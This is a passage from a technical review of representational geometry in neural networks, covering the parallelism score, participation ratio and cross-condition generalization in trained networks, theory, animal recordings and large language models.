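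To check this explanation, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1 so that it levelled off at both ends. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU to make it linear around zero had a much smaller effect, so levelling off at both ends was the main cause.

The arrangement of the inputs also affected whether networks formed an abstract code. When the label was an exclusive-or (XOR) of the inputs, neither tanh nor ReLU networks formed one in a single layer. As the researchers made the two answers easier to separate linearly, tanh networks switched to an abstract code once separability passed a small threshold, while ReLU networks changed gradually. With five or ten hidden layers, tanh networks also matched their targets more closely. In image classifiers whose ten classes were grouped into five labels, the choice of activation function affected the PS and CCGP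 in the same direction, though by varying amounts.

More training noise can raise or lower abstraction, depending on the task and the activation function. Alleman and colleagues varied the noise during training but measured every code with the same test noise. As training noise increased, tanh networks switched sharply from abstract codes to ones that preserved the arrangement of the inputs. The switch happened at a higher noise level when the labels were easier to separate. ReLU networks changed less, and a modest amount of noise made their codes match the targets slightly better. Noise had a different effect in Vafidis and colleagues' recurrent networks, where it made the correct outputs depend on distance from the boundary. Alleman and colleagues' inputs came from separate clusters with fixed labels, and noise mainly made it harder to find the direction that distinguished the labels.

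### The lowest-cost code

These experiments show what networks learn from particular starting points. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the code that a network would have if training found the best possible weights. Their network has one hidden layer and a separate output for each binary latent variable, and the loss is the squared output error plus a penalty on the squared weights. All conditions are equally common, and the inputs are equally long and uncorrelated with one another. They prove that the PS is exactly 1 at every global minimum of the loss for ReLU networks with at least two hidden units per variable.

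In these solutions, each active unit responds to one value of one variable. If the variables are shape and colour, there are circle units, triangle units, red units and blue units. Changing a circle to a triangle turns the circle units off and the triangle units on, whatever the colour, so the coding vector for shape is the same for red and blue objects. The mean activity vectors for the conditions form a square with two variables and a cube with three, so the PR equals the number of variables.

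A network with one unit per conjunction can also produce the correct outputs, but it needs larger weights. Suppose the penalties on both layers are equal and small enough for the network to fit the labels almost exactly. The lowest possible penalty is then higher for the conjunction code than for the factorised code, by about 15 per cent with two variables and 46 per cent with three. The factorised code has a lower penalty because each unit is used in several conditions.

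The result also holds for correlated inputs if they vary at least as much along the directions of the task variables as along any other direction that distinguishes the conditions, including interactions between the variables. If an interaction is stronger than the variables, the proof no longer applies, and the PS can fall. Scaling up the outputs for some variables turns the square into a rectangle, which lowers the PR but leaves the PS at 1.

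Wang and colleagues also prove that a PS of 1 is optimal for tanh and similar functions as the hidden layer becomes very wide. Single tanh units, however, generally respond to mixtures of variables. For deeper ReLU networks, they find a solution that is abstract in every layer and has a lower loss than any nearby set of weights, but a better solution could exist further away.

Training may not reach the weights that a proof shows are best. In Alleman and colleagues' networks, ReLU units often strengthened the preferences they had at the start of training, and the networks kept much of the input structure despite performing well.

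### How the parallelism score changes during training

Yang and colleagues calculate the whole course of training for a simpler network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. The task has two variables, such as shape and colour. The ratio ν is the strength of their interaction divided by the strength of shape, so the PS for shape is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). νx and νy are the same ratio for the inputs and the target outputs. They assume that the components are perpendicular and that the readout is always the best one for the current hidden activity, with a small penalty on the readout weights only.

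Under these assumptions, each component of the hidden activity grows independently. Its strength λ follows

dλ/dt = 2γ λ λx λy / (1 + γλ)²

where λx and λy are the component's strengths in the inputs and targets, and a larger γ means a weaker penalty. Early in training, γλ is much smaller than 1, so the component grows exponentially at a rate proportional to λxλy. Once γλ is large, the right-hand side is approximately 2λxλy/(γλ). Growth then slows, and λ² increases in proportion to λxλy and time. After long training, λ is therefore proportional to the square root of λxλy. Dividing the value for the interaction by the value for shape gives ν = √(νxνy), so

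final PS = (1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy))

Suppose νx = 0.5 and νy = 0.08, so the PS is 0.33 in the inputs and 0.85 in the targets. The square root of the product of the two ratios is 0.2, so the final PS is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. If the targets contain no interaction, as when the network has separate outputs for shape and colour, νy is zero and the final PS is 1 for any inputs. Other training objectives can have targets with interactions. Yang and colleagues suggest that νy may be substantial in next-word prediction.

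The PS can rise above its final value during training. In this example, shape initially grows at 25 times the rate of the interaction, which pushes the PS towards 1. The growth of shape then slows, the interaction partly catches up, and the PS falls back to 0.67. Smaller starting weights give a longer period of exponential growth and therefore a higher peak. The table uses Yang and colleagues' exact solution for this example, starting from a PS of 0.33.

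| Starting strength of shape (γλ) | Highest PS during training | Final PS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The top row corresponds to rich learning and the bottom row to lazy learning. As the starting weights become smaller, the period in which the PS stays near 1 grows without limit. A researcher who stops training during that period would measure an almost perfect PS, even though further training would lower it.

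### Depth and nonlinearity

In a deeper linear network whose layers grow in step, the targets have more influence on the last hidden layer. With L hidden layers, Yang and colleagues' formula for the final ratio in that layer is equivalent to

ν = νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1))

With the same inputs and targets as before, the final PS is 0.67 for one hidden layer, 0.74 for two and 0.80 for five. It approaches 0.85, the PS of the targets, as the network gets deeper. Depth increases the PS only when the targets have a higher PS than the inputs. Within a single network, the PS changes gradually from the inputs to the last hidden layer.

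Yang and colleagues tested these predictions in small ResNets, which are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. The networks learned about shape and colour from computer-generated images in which size, orientation and background colours also varied. As predicted, larger starting weights lowered the peak PS in the last layer, and deeper networks ended training with a higher PS. In an eight-layer network, the final PS was also higher in later layers.

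In very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, the final PS depends on the activation function. An S-shaped function similar to tanh can give nearly the same final PS as the linear formula. With ReLU, targets without an interaction no longer guarantee a PS of 1. When shape and colour are equally strong, the final PS of the weighted sums is 1 only if νx is at most 1, which matches the limit on input interactions in Wang and colleagues' proof. If νx = 2, the final PS is about 0.47 with ReLU but 1 in a linear network. ReLU's greater dependence on the inputs agrees with Alleman and colleagues' experiments.

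Yang and colleagues also prove that, in their wide networks, applying either kind of function cannot move the PS further from zero. A positive PS is therefore usually lower when measured on the units' outputs than on their weighted sums. The proof assumes that the weighted sums are Gaussian across units, which is not true of the separate groups of units in Wang and colleagues' optimal ReLU code, where the outputs have a PS of exactly 1.

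In another experiment with the same image set, Yang and colleagues tracked the PS of a deep convolutional network throughout training. The PS rose to a peak, then fell and settled well below 1. The linear theory can explain the peak and the fall if the targets contain an interaction. But if the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, the linear formula gives a final PS of 1, so something outside the linear theory, such as the activation function, would have to cause the lower plateau.

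## What the measures predict about generalization

Papers that relate the two measures to generalization use the word for different outcomes. For a network that has learned about shape and colour, there are at least four:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| New samples | After learning from some red circles, a decoder classifies red circles of other sizes |
| New combinations of known values | After learning from red circles, red triangles and blue circles, a network handles blue triangles |
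| New tasks on the same variables | The hidden layer stays fixed while a new readout learns a different rule about shape and colour |
| Several tasks at once | A network reports the shape of one object and the colour of another at the same time |

Success at one type of generalization doesn't imply success at another. The regular tetrahedron, for example, allows a linear decoder to classify new samples but not new combinations. The strongest results for the parallelism score (PS) concern new combinations, while those for the participation ratio (PR) mostly concern new samples and new tasks.

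### From the parallelism score to decoder error

Yang and colleagues derive a formula for how often a decoder trained in one context fails in another. Suppose a researcher trains a shape decoder on red pictures and tests it on blue ones. The decoder's weight vector is the coding vector for shape in red pictures, scaled to length 1. Let **u** be the coding vector for shape in blue pictures, which points from circle to triangle.

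The researcher subtracts the midpoint of the two blue condition means from every blue picture's activity, which centres blue triangles on **u**/2 and blue circles on −**u**/2. The decoder's output is the dot product of the activity with the weights. For the average blue triangle, this equals ‖**u**‖ × PS / 2, where ‖**u**‖ is the length of **u** and PS is the cosine between the two coding vectors. For the average blue circle, it equals −‖**u**‖ × PS / 2.

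Individual pictures scatter around these averages. If the outputs for each shape follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, the decoder gets a triangle wrong whenever the scatter pushes its output below zero. The probability is the same for circles, so

error ≈ Φ(−‖**u**‖ × PS / (2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| PS | Error if ‖**u**‖ = 2σ | Error if ‖**u**‖ = 4σ | Error if ‖**u**‖ = 20σ |
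|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 16% | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 34% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 69% | 84% | almost 100% |

A higher PS reduces the error only if the length of the coding vector and the noise stay the same. A weakly parallel code with little noise can transfer as well as a perfectly parallel one with more noise. This is why, without noise, decoders for the distorted square work until the PS reaches 0.

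The formula also explains why transfer can be better in one direction than the other. In the trapezoid, the blue coding vector for shape is a fifth as long as the red one. With σ = 0.1, a decoder trained on red pictures misclassifies 16 per cent of blue ones, while a decoder trained on blue pictures makes almost no errors on red ones.

With more than two contexts, the formula applies to each pair separately, and the average PS is not enough to calculate the average error. If ‖**u**‖ = 4σ and every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the average error is 16 per cent. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half have a cosine of 0, the average PS is still 0.5, but the average error is 26 per cent.

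The derivation assumes that the decoder's weights follow the difference between two means and that the scatter is Gaussian and equally large for both shapes. Other linear decoders may tilt their boundaries to reduce the effect of elongated noise, in which case the PS no longer gives the angle relevant to generalization.

Centring matters more, because it moves the decoder's threshold to the right place for the new context. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) normally keeps the threshold from training. For the square whose blue corners are shifted by 0.6 along the shape direction, again with σ = 0.1, the PS is 1 and the formula predicts less than one error in a million. But a decoder that keeps its threshold from the red pictures classifies 84 per cent of blue circles as triangles, so its overall error is 42 per cent. Centring the activity requires pictures from the new context,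 either with labels or with equal numbers of circles and triangles.

In a deep network with rectified linear (ReLU) units and artificial data, Yang and colleagues found that the formula's predictions closely tracked the measured transfer error throughout training. They also analysed recordings from two areas of the macaque visual system, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, which processes images at a later stage. They classified objects as natural or not, and as having limbs or not. Both properties had a higher PS in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, and decoders for them transferred better there. The formula predicts better transfer when PS is higher, although longer coding vectors or less noise would also improve transfer.

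### Unseen combinations of rules

Decoder transfer evaluates a readout that the researcher adds. Ito and colleagues instead tested whether networks themselves could handle new combinations of rules. They used the same task they had given to volunteers, which has 64 combinations of sensory, logic and motor rules. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and four outputs, one for each finger.

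Some networks first learned single rules, such as pressing the finger named by a motor rule or reporting whether a stimulus was red. Others learned pairs of rules, such as pressing one finger if the stimulus was red and another if it was not. A third group learned the single rules and then the pairs. None of this pretraining included a complete three-rule task. Ito and colleagues then tested the networks on all 64 three-rule tasks without further training. Guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy.

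| Pretraining | Rise in PS compared with no pretraining (t statistic) | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23% |
| Single rules | 5.3 | 32% |
| Pairs of rules | 8.5 | 71% |
| Single rules, then pairs | 3.0 | 92% |

The t statistic is the difference in average PS divided by its standard error, so it measures the reliability of the rise rather than its size. All three rises were statistically significant. During the combined pretraining, PS and accuracy on unseen combinations had a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations directly helped the networks generalize.

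The evidence for that causal claim is weaker than the correlation suggests. The PS and accuracy both rose during pretraining, and any other quantity that rose steadily would also have correlated with accuracy. Learning single rules before the pairs increased accuracy from 71 to 92 per cent without a significant increase in the PS. Pretraining also taught the networks parts of the computation, such as how to apply a logic rule to a colour, which could improve accuracy regardless of the geometry.

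Another limitation is that the researchers measured the PS with only the rule inputs switched on, the stimulus inputs set to zero and noise added. The score therefore describes how a network encoded its instructions, not how it applied them to stimuli. Longer coding vectors could also explain some of the increase, because noise changes their direction less. A more direct test is to change the PS of a trained network and measure transfer again, as Yang and colleagues did in a language model by removing a nonlinear step.

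Networks also learned to recombine rules from the full task alone. A network without pretraining that had learned 60 of the 64 combinations was 96 per cent accurate on the other four, but it needed up to 4.2 times as many training samples as the network with combined pretraining. When networks learned only four combinations, those without pretraining were 29 per cent accurate on the rest, compared with 58 per cent for those pretrained on single rules and 87 per cent for those pretrained on pairs. The volunteers, who had also practised four combinations, were 84 per cent accurate.

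### When a factorised code fails to recombine

A factorised code guarantees correct recombination in one case, when the readout computes a weighted sum of the hidden activity plus a constant and the correct output is a sum of separate contributions from shape and colour. The readout's output for blue triangles then equals its output for blue circles, plus that for red triangles, minus that for red circles. The correct outputs follow the same equation, so a readout that gives the right values for those three conditions also gives the right value for blue triangles. This holds even for the shifted square, because the blue circles in the training set fix the threshold.

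The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear layers or to outputs that depend on an interaction. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) showed this with a drawing task in *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations*, the first version of *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. Networks received horizontal and vertical coordinates, x and y, and had to produce an image of a blurred spot at that position. The training set left out spots in a central region of the image, but included every x and every y from that region in other combinations.

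Separate units encoded x and y, so the inputs were fully factorised and the PS for each coordinate was exactly 1 at the input. Even so, the networks failed in the central region, whether the researchers encoded each coordinate as a single number or as a pattern over many units. The networks often drew several spots, which lined up with the correct x or y. Liang and colleagues found that the networks were superimposing images they had memorised for the same x or y.

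The factorised structure weakened as activity passed through the layers. Linear readouts of x and y became less accurate, and the effects of small changes in x and y became less perpendicular.

The image also contains an interaction, because the brightness of the spot at each pixel is a horizontal profile multiplied by a vertical one. Adding the two profiles would give a cross. When Liang and colleagues trained networks only on vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing one coordinate, the networks drew crossed stripes for unseen pairs of coordinates. Adding a few spots from outside the central region to the training set taught them to draw a spot where the stripes would cross, including inside that region.

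Training on stripes also needed much less data. For an image N pixels wide, the stripes-only training set contained 2N images. Networks trained only on spots needed a training set that grew in proportion to N³ to place 90 per cent of the spots correctly. A second remedy had the network expand each coordinate into image-sized patterns, with penalties that kept the patterns simple. Both methods encouraged the network to keep x and y separate in the image itself, not only at the input.

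### A formula for new tasks on the same variables

The PR appears in a formula for a different outcome. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, consider a fixed hidden layer and many possible tasks, each of which divides the space of latent variables with a random flat boundary. For each task, a simple linear decoder learns from p labelled samples. Its weights are the average of the activity multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so with equal numbers of each label they point along the difference between the two class means. The formula gives the decoder's error on new samples, averaged over all the tasks:

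error = (1/π) arctan √( π / (2p c² PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 )

C is the covariance matrix of the units, V is the covariance matrix of the latent variables, and B contains the covariance of each unit with each variable. Part of the units' covariance, BV⁻¹Bᵀ, comes from their linear relationship with the variables. The rest, C − BV⁻¹Bᵀ, counts as noise.

- The PR is Tr(C)² / Tr(C²), computed from individual responses and therefore including noise. It ranges from 1 to the number of units.
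- The neural–latent correlation, c = Tr(BBᵀ) / (Tr(C) Tr(V)), measures how strongly single units follow the variables. It ranges from 0 to 1, but with d independent variables of equal variance it cannot exceed 1/d.
- Signal–signal factorization, f = Tr(BBᵀ)² / (Tr(V) Tr(BᵀBV⁻¹BᵀB)), is highest when independent variables have perpendicular axes of equal strength. It ranges from 0 to 1.
- Signal–noise factorization, s = Tr(BBᵀ)² / (Tr(V) Tr(Bᵀ(C − BV⁻¹Bᵀ)B)), is high when little noise lies along the coding directions. It ranges from 0 to infinity.

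Increasing any of these terms while holding the others fixed reduces the error. Because f is at most 1, the quantity under the square root is never negative, and the error lies between 0 and 0.5. Only the part containing c and the PR depends on the number of samples, p, and it shrinks to zero as p grows. The derivation assumes Gaussian activity and large numbers of units, variables and samples.

This example compares four codes for 20 independent variables, each with a variance of 1, using a decoder that learns from 100 samples. The first code gives each variable its own perpendicular axis with a variance of 1 and has no noise. The second and third add noise with a total variance of 20 in directions perpendicular to all the coding axes. The fourth has no noise, but ten of the variables move the activity three times as far as the other ten.

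| Code | PR | c | f | s | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, equal axes | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | infinite | 16% |
| Noise in 5 directions | 16 | 0.025 | 1 | infinite | 29% |
| Same noise spread over 80 directions | 64 | 0.025 | 1 | infinite | 18% |
| No noise, unequal axes | 12.2 | 0.05 | 0.61 | infinite | 26% |

For noise in 5 directions, the quantity under the square root is π / (2 × 100 × 0.025² × 16), or π/2. Spreading the noise over 80 directions quadruples the PR and leaves the other three terms the same, which reduces that quantity to π/8. A decoder trained on a limited sample picks up some accidental weight along every noisy direction. That weight causes the most error in directions with a lot of noise, so many slightly noisy directions are less harmful than a few very noisy ones.

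With unlimited samples, the error would fall to zero for the first three codes but only to 21 per cent for the last. The simple decoder gives too much weight to the ten strong variables, however much data it has. A more flexible linear decoder could correct this, since the code has no noise. Even so, in all of Wakhloo and colleagues' analyses, the errors of a support vector classifier, another linear decoder, correlated strongly with those of the simple one.

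### Why low dimension and high dimension can both help

The low dimensionality of factorised codes is largely compatible with the apparent benefit of a high PR in the formula, once the signal and the noise are separated. For independent variables of equal variance, f is the PR of the signal divided by the number of variables. A factorised code reaches the maximum f of 1 when its signal has one dimension for each variable, as in the first row of the table. The benefit of a high PR therefore comes from filling the dimensions that a factorised code needs, not from adding more dimensions to the signal.

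Noise can take the total PR much higher, but adding noise doesn't help. The total variance Tr(C) appears in both c and the PR, and it cancels when they are combined:

c² PR = Tr(BBᵀ)² / (Tr(V)² Tr(C²))

Adding independent noise always increases Tr(C²), so it raises the error even when it raises the PR. In the table, the code with noise in 80 directions has a PR of 64 but a slightly higher error than the noise-free code, which has a PR of 20. A higher PR is an advantage only when it comes from spreading the same amount of noise over more directions.

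The interaction component also counts as noise in this formula, because an interaction between independent variables is uncorrelated with each of them. Distorting a square or cube can raise its PR, but it cannot improve average performance on these tasks. The distortion could help with an exclusive-or (XOR) task, which the formula does not cover because no flat boundary through the space of variables can define it.

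The formula also assumes that training and test samples come from the same distribution, so it doesn't predict performance on combinations left out of training. Wakhloo and colleagues name this as a direction for future work. The formula can therefore predict good performance for a code with a high PR that still fails to transfer from red pictures to blue ones.

When Wakhloo and colleagues calculated the best possible code, they found that it represents independent variables along perpendicular directions whatever the amount of data. What changes is how much of the activity each variable gets. If the i-th variable has variance ωᵢ, the variance along its direction in the best code is proportional to

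ωᵢ / (2pωᵢ + πΣω)

Variables with more variance have more influence on the labels of these tasks. When samples are scarce, the best code emphasises those variables, and as the number of samples p grows, it moves towards giving all variables equal variance. With ten variables of variance 4 and ten of variance 1, the best code has a PR of about 16 for 10 samples and almost 20 for 1,000. In *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026), Chung explains that simple representations help a learner pick up the important features quickly, while more detailed ones become useful as the learner gains experience.

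### How the participation ratio changed in networks and animals

Wakhloo and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 500 tasks that shared 40 latent variables, then tested the simple decoder on 300 new tasks. Each ReLU step raised the PR and lowered c, and each linear step did the opposite. The decoder's error changed little between most steps, although it was lower in later layers. Measuring the same network before and after a ReLU could therefore give very different PRs but almost the same decoder performance.

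In a network that located 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs, the PR rose from layer to layer while c fell. Both kinds of factorization increased, and the error decreased. The formula's predictions were slightly biased for these images, but they explained 98.8 per cent of the variance in the measured error.

The PR changed less regularly in recordings from eight rats learning to alternate between the arms of a maze over eight sessions. Wakhloo and colleagues measured how well the simple decoder could learn tasks based on a rat's position and velocity from the activity of neurons in the prefrontal cortex or hippocampus. The decoder's error fell quickly over the first four sessions, as did the rats' errors. The total PR also fell during those sessions, then began to rise once performance levelled off.

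To separate activity related to navigation from the rest, the researchers predicted each neuron's firing rate from the rat's position and velocity and computed the PR of the predictions. This PR rose throughout the eight sessions. They concluded that the total PR fell early on because activity unrelated to navigation was suppressed. In the later sessions, the PR rose and c fell, which matched their theory of the best code. Their simulated networks showed changes near the start of training similar to those in the rats' first sessions.

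The total PR therefore rose in one half of the experiment and fell in the other, and the largest improvement came while it was falling. These values came from random groups of only 19 or 24 neurons, and Wakhloo and colleagues caution that the PR of recorded neurons may not reflect that of the whole population.

### Higher dimension without better transfer

In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) studied a setting where a higher PR should also help, all else being equal. They trained four kinds of network to identify the rule behind a row of three images, such as "constant shape" or an increasing number of objects. They used 35 rules for training and kept five others for testing. In each test, a network processed a sample row that followed one of the new rules, then two other rows, only one of which followed the same rule. The answer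 was correct if the network's activity for that row was closer to its activity for the sample than its activity for the other row was.

Here the PR measures variation within a condition, meaning the spread of activity among rows that follow a single rule. The theory predicts the error from a signal-to-noise ratio that also depends on the signal, which is the squared distance between the centres of two rules' clouds relative to the clouds' size. If the clouds are the same size and do not vary along the line between their centres, the ratio is proportional to the signal times √PR, so doubling the signal raises the ratio as much as quadrupling the PR.

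The predictions closely matched the measured errors in all four kinds of network, but the network with the highest PR did not necessarily make the fewest errors. Training raised the PR for the new rules in ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a network called WReN. It lowered the PR in the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), which made the fewest errors because its signal increased much more than that of the other networks. Differences in signal also explained which types of rule led to the most errors in each network, whereas the PR had no consistent relationship with those errors.

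In all four networks, the PR tended to fall as the signal rose during training. Shang and colleagues attribute this to compression, in which activity for the new rules moved into the low-dimensional space that the network had developed for the 35 familiar rules. This separated the rules but left less room for variation within each. In the early layers of ResNet-50, however, the PR rose before the signal did and accounted for the first improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio.

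Training the SCL with different loss functions also changed the geometry. One loss pulled the activity for each row towards the centre of its rule's cloud. It gave a high PR but the weakest signal, and the error on new rules was 22.7 per cent. A second loss, designed to maximise the predicted signal-to-noise ratio, gave a lower error than the first, at 16.2 per cent. This error was not significantly different from that of the standard classification loss, even though the second loss gave a higher PR than the standard one.

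### Several tasks at once

Performing tasks simultaneously can favour a code with a lower PS. *Geometry of Shared Representations* (Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that receives a colour and a word and can respond to either by speaking or pointing. A shared code has one unit for each input and one for each kind of response, while a separated code has different colour and word units for speaking and pointing.

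In the shared code, the four tasks form a square, with a PR of 2 and a PS of 1 for both variables. But saying the colour while pointing to the word activates all four units, as does saying the word while pointing to the colour, so the activity does not determine which input belongs to which response. This happens because the two pairs of opposite corners of a square have equal sums, which also prevents a linear decoder from reading XOR from a square.

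The separated code breaks this equality with an interaction component. In the simple version that Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues describe, it has a PR of 2.27 and a PS of 0 for the choice of input and 0.5 for the choice of response. A researcher looking for abstraction would prefer the shared code, but only the separated code can keep the two tasks separate.

Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues trained networks either on one task at a time or on several at once, in ten variants with different sizes and training data. They tested how well several measures of the hidden activity identified the type of training, and how strongly each correlated with the error when the network performed several tasks together. Only two kinds of measure identified the type of training with more than 95 per cent accuracy and had a correlation above 0.75 with the error in every variant. One was a group of dimension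 estimates that included a form of the PR. The other was a new measure based on how far four task means depart from a parallelogram.

In three example datasets, networks whose task means were close to a parallelogram had a mean squared error of 0.31 to 0.33 when performing five tasks at once, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for networks whose task means were far from one.

The researchers also checked whether the parallelogram measure and the error were correlated only because both changed steadily during training. They alternated between training on single tasks and training on several at once, which made the error rise and fall repeatedly. The correlation remained 0.96. However, networks take longer to learn separated codes than shared ones, which let tasks that use the same input benefit from one another's training.

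## Measurements in large language and vision models

For the small networks described so far, researchers knew the latent variables and could generate as many examples of each condition as they wanted. A pretrained model learns from text or photographs that nobody has sorted into conditions. The formulas for the participation ratio (PR) and the parallelism score (PS) still apply, but a researcher must first choose which activity to measure and which inputs to compare. These choices can change the scores by more than the effect under study.

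### Tokens, layers and matched conditions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to a running vector for that token, called the residual stream. A model with 35 blocks therefore gives 35 residual vectors per token.

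In the models discussed here, a token's activity depends only on that token and earlier ones, so researchers have to measure activity at a token that comes after the information defining the condition. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the verb was negated. They compared two positions, the verb and the last token of the sentence, and chose the position and layer where adding or subtracting the negation direction worked best. They then tested that choice on other sentences.

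The last layer needs particular care because its activity directly determines the next word. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that some last-layer dimensions take extreme values for most inputs and help models predict common words by default. Zeng and Wang leave out the last layer for a similar reason, as well as the initial embedding, which depends mainly on the token and not on its context.

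Matched pairs are easy to build when a variable can change without affecting anything else, as with an added "not", but for natural vocabulary the interaction component may be unavoidable. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the activity for a word such as "walk" into contributions from the word and its grammatical class (noun or verb), and an interaction between them. In all six pretrained models tested, the interaction was present and grew across layers. It also overlapped with the other two components, so (S − I)/(S + I) only approximates the PS for such data.

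An interaction does not prove that a model has memorised combinations. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks with rectified linear (ReLU) units on artificial languages that had no interaction. They still detected an interaction in the networks' hidden activity in 45 per cent of runs, against an expected false-positive rate of 5 per cent. In the widest networks, the interaction accounted for a median of only 0.6 per cent of the measured structure.

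### When one dimension dominates

Some pretrained models have a few dimensions with far larger values than the rest. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the change caused by negation separately in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, then compared the four directions. The table shows the mean cosine between them with and without the largest dimension.

| Model | Largest dimension's share of squared length | Mean cosine, all dimensions | Mean cosine without it |
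|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Suppose one dimension accounts for shares ρ₁ and ρ₂ of the squared lengths of two coding vectors and has the same sign in both. If the remaining dimensions have a cosine of c, the full cosine is

√(ρ₁ρ₂) + √((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂)) × c

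When both shares are 0.89 and c is 0.64, as in Gemma-3-4B, the cosine is 0.96. With the same c but shares of 0.002 and 0.527, the smallest and largest in Gemma-3-1B, it falls to 0.47. The same kind of dimension can therefore raise or lower a PS.

In the Gemma models, the large dimension had almost no effect on negation. Adding an English negation direction to a model's activity made it translate positive sentences as negative ones, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. Removing the large dimension from these directions, while keeping their length the same, changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average. The lower cosines of about 0.65 were also enough for transfer. Across the six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the English direction added negation in 48 to 100 per cent of eligible sentences in the four languages and removed it in 77 to 99 per cent.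 Random directions of the same length never added negation in the typical run and rarely removed it.

A large dimension affects the PS or a centred PR only if it varies, because subtraction removes a constant value. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), one coordinate of GPT-2's sentence vectors held 41 per cent of the variance. That alone limits the PR to 1/0.41², or about 5.9, and the measured value was about 2 out of 768 dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two principal components explained 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while models without such extreme values needed hundreds of components to explain that much.

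Removing dominant directions is sometimes harmful. Parupudi removed the top ten directions from each of 19 text-encoding models and measured how well cosines between sentences correlated with reference labels. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, the average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions made little difference. In the other ten models, the correlation fell slightly because the top directions contained useful information. Reporting scores both with and without the largest dimensions is therefore safer than routinely removing them.

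### Inferring a hidden rule from text

Zeng and Wang tested whether parallel coding accompanies a particular kind of generalization. Each session used four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq", each with a correct response of "left" or "right". Correct responses earned $25 or $5, and wrong ones earned nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct response for all four words reversed without warning, so each session alternated between two sets of rules, called contexts.

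After seeing one word under the reversed rules, a learner that infers the context can respond correctly to the other three before seeing them again, whereas a learner that memorises each word separately has to relearn all four. Zeng and Wang therefore scored the model's response the first time a second word appeared after each reversal. They classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on these trials was significantly above chance, and excluded sessions in which the model had not reliably learned the rules before each reversal.

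Eleven Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, were each tested in 30 sessions. The prompt listed every earlier trial with its correct response and reward, whatever the model had chosen. Only 16.2 per cent of valid sessions showed inference, and the proportion rose with model size. In those sessions, accuracy fell to near zero on the first trial after a reversal and recovered to about 80 per cent on the next test. Among people who inferred the context, accuracy recovered to over 90 per cent.

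To measure the geometry, Zeng and Wang kept only correct trials and sorted them into eight conditions by context, response and reward. Each condition corresponds to one word in one context. They computed decoding accuracy, parallelism score and cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) for all 35 ways to split the conditions into two groups of four. They used activity from both before and after adding the current word to the prompt.

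Four of the groupings had names: context, response, reward and a division of the words into two pairs. Only context had consistently higher scores in sessions with inference. With activity from the intermediate layers joined into one vector, the PS for context before the current word was 0.70 with inference and 0.60 without it. After the word, it was 0.55 with inference and 0.47 without it. CCGP for context was also higher with inference, at 0.91 against 0.88 before the word and 0.67 against 0.58 after it. After the word, the response was easier to decode in sessions with inference, but its coding directions were less parallel.

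The PS in that analysis comes from the best of 24 pairings, which can hide reversals. A second analysis avoided the problem by using context coding vectors that each connected the same word across the two contexts. Its results before the current word appeared show how the code changed with depth:

| Layers | Context CCGP, without / with inference | Context PS, without / with inference |
|---|---|---|
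| Lower | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.17 / 0.23 |
| Middle | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Higher | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.56 / 0.66 |

After the word appeared, the higher layers had a CCGP of 0.81 and a PS of 0.45 in sessions without inference, compared with 0.92 and 0.53 in sessions with inference. Word identity had a CCGP of about 0.99 and a PS of about 0.96 in both kinds of session. The models therefore had a stable code for the words even when they failed to infer the context.

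A layer that encodes only the current word would have an average CCGP of 0.125 in the eight-condition analysis, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline when the word is present. Each test leaves out one condition from each context. In 12 of the 16 choices, the two conditions have different words, and the decoder has seen each word only in the opposite context, so it gets both wrong. In the other four, the two conditions have the same word and the score is 0.5. The CCGP of 0.29 that Zeng and Wang report for the lower layers of models not trained for this task is therefore compatible with activity that mostly encodes the word.

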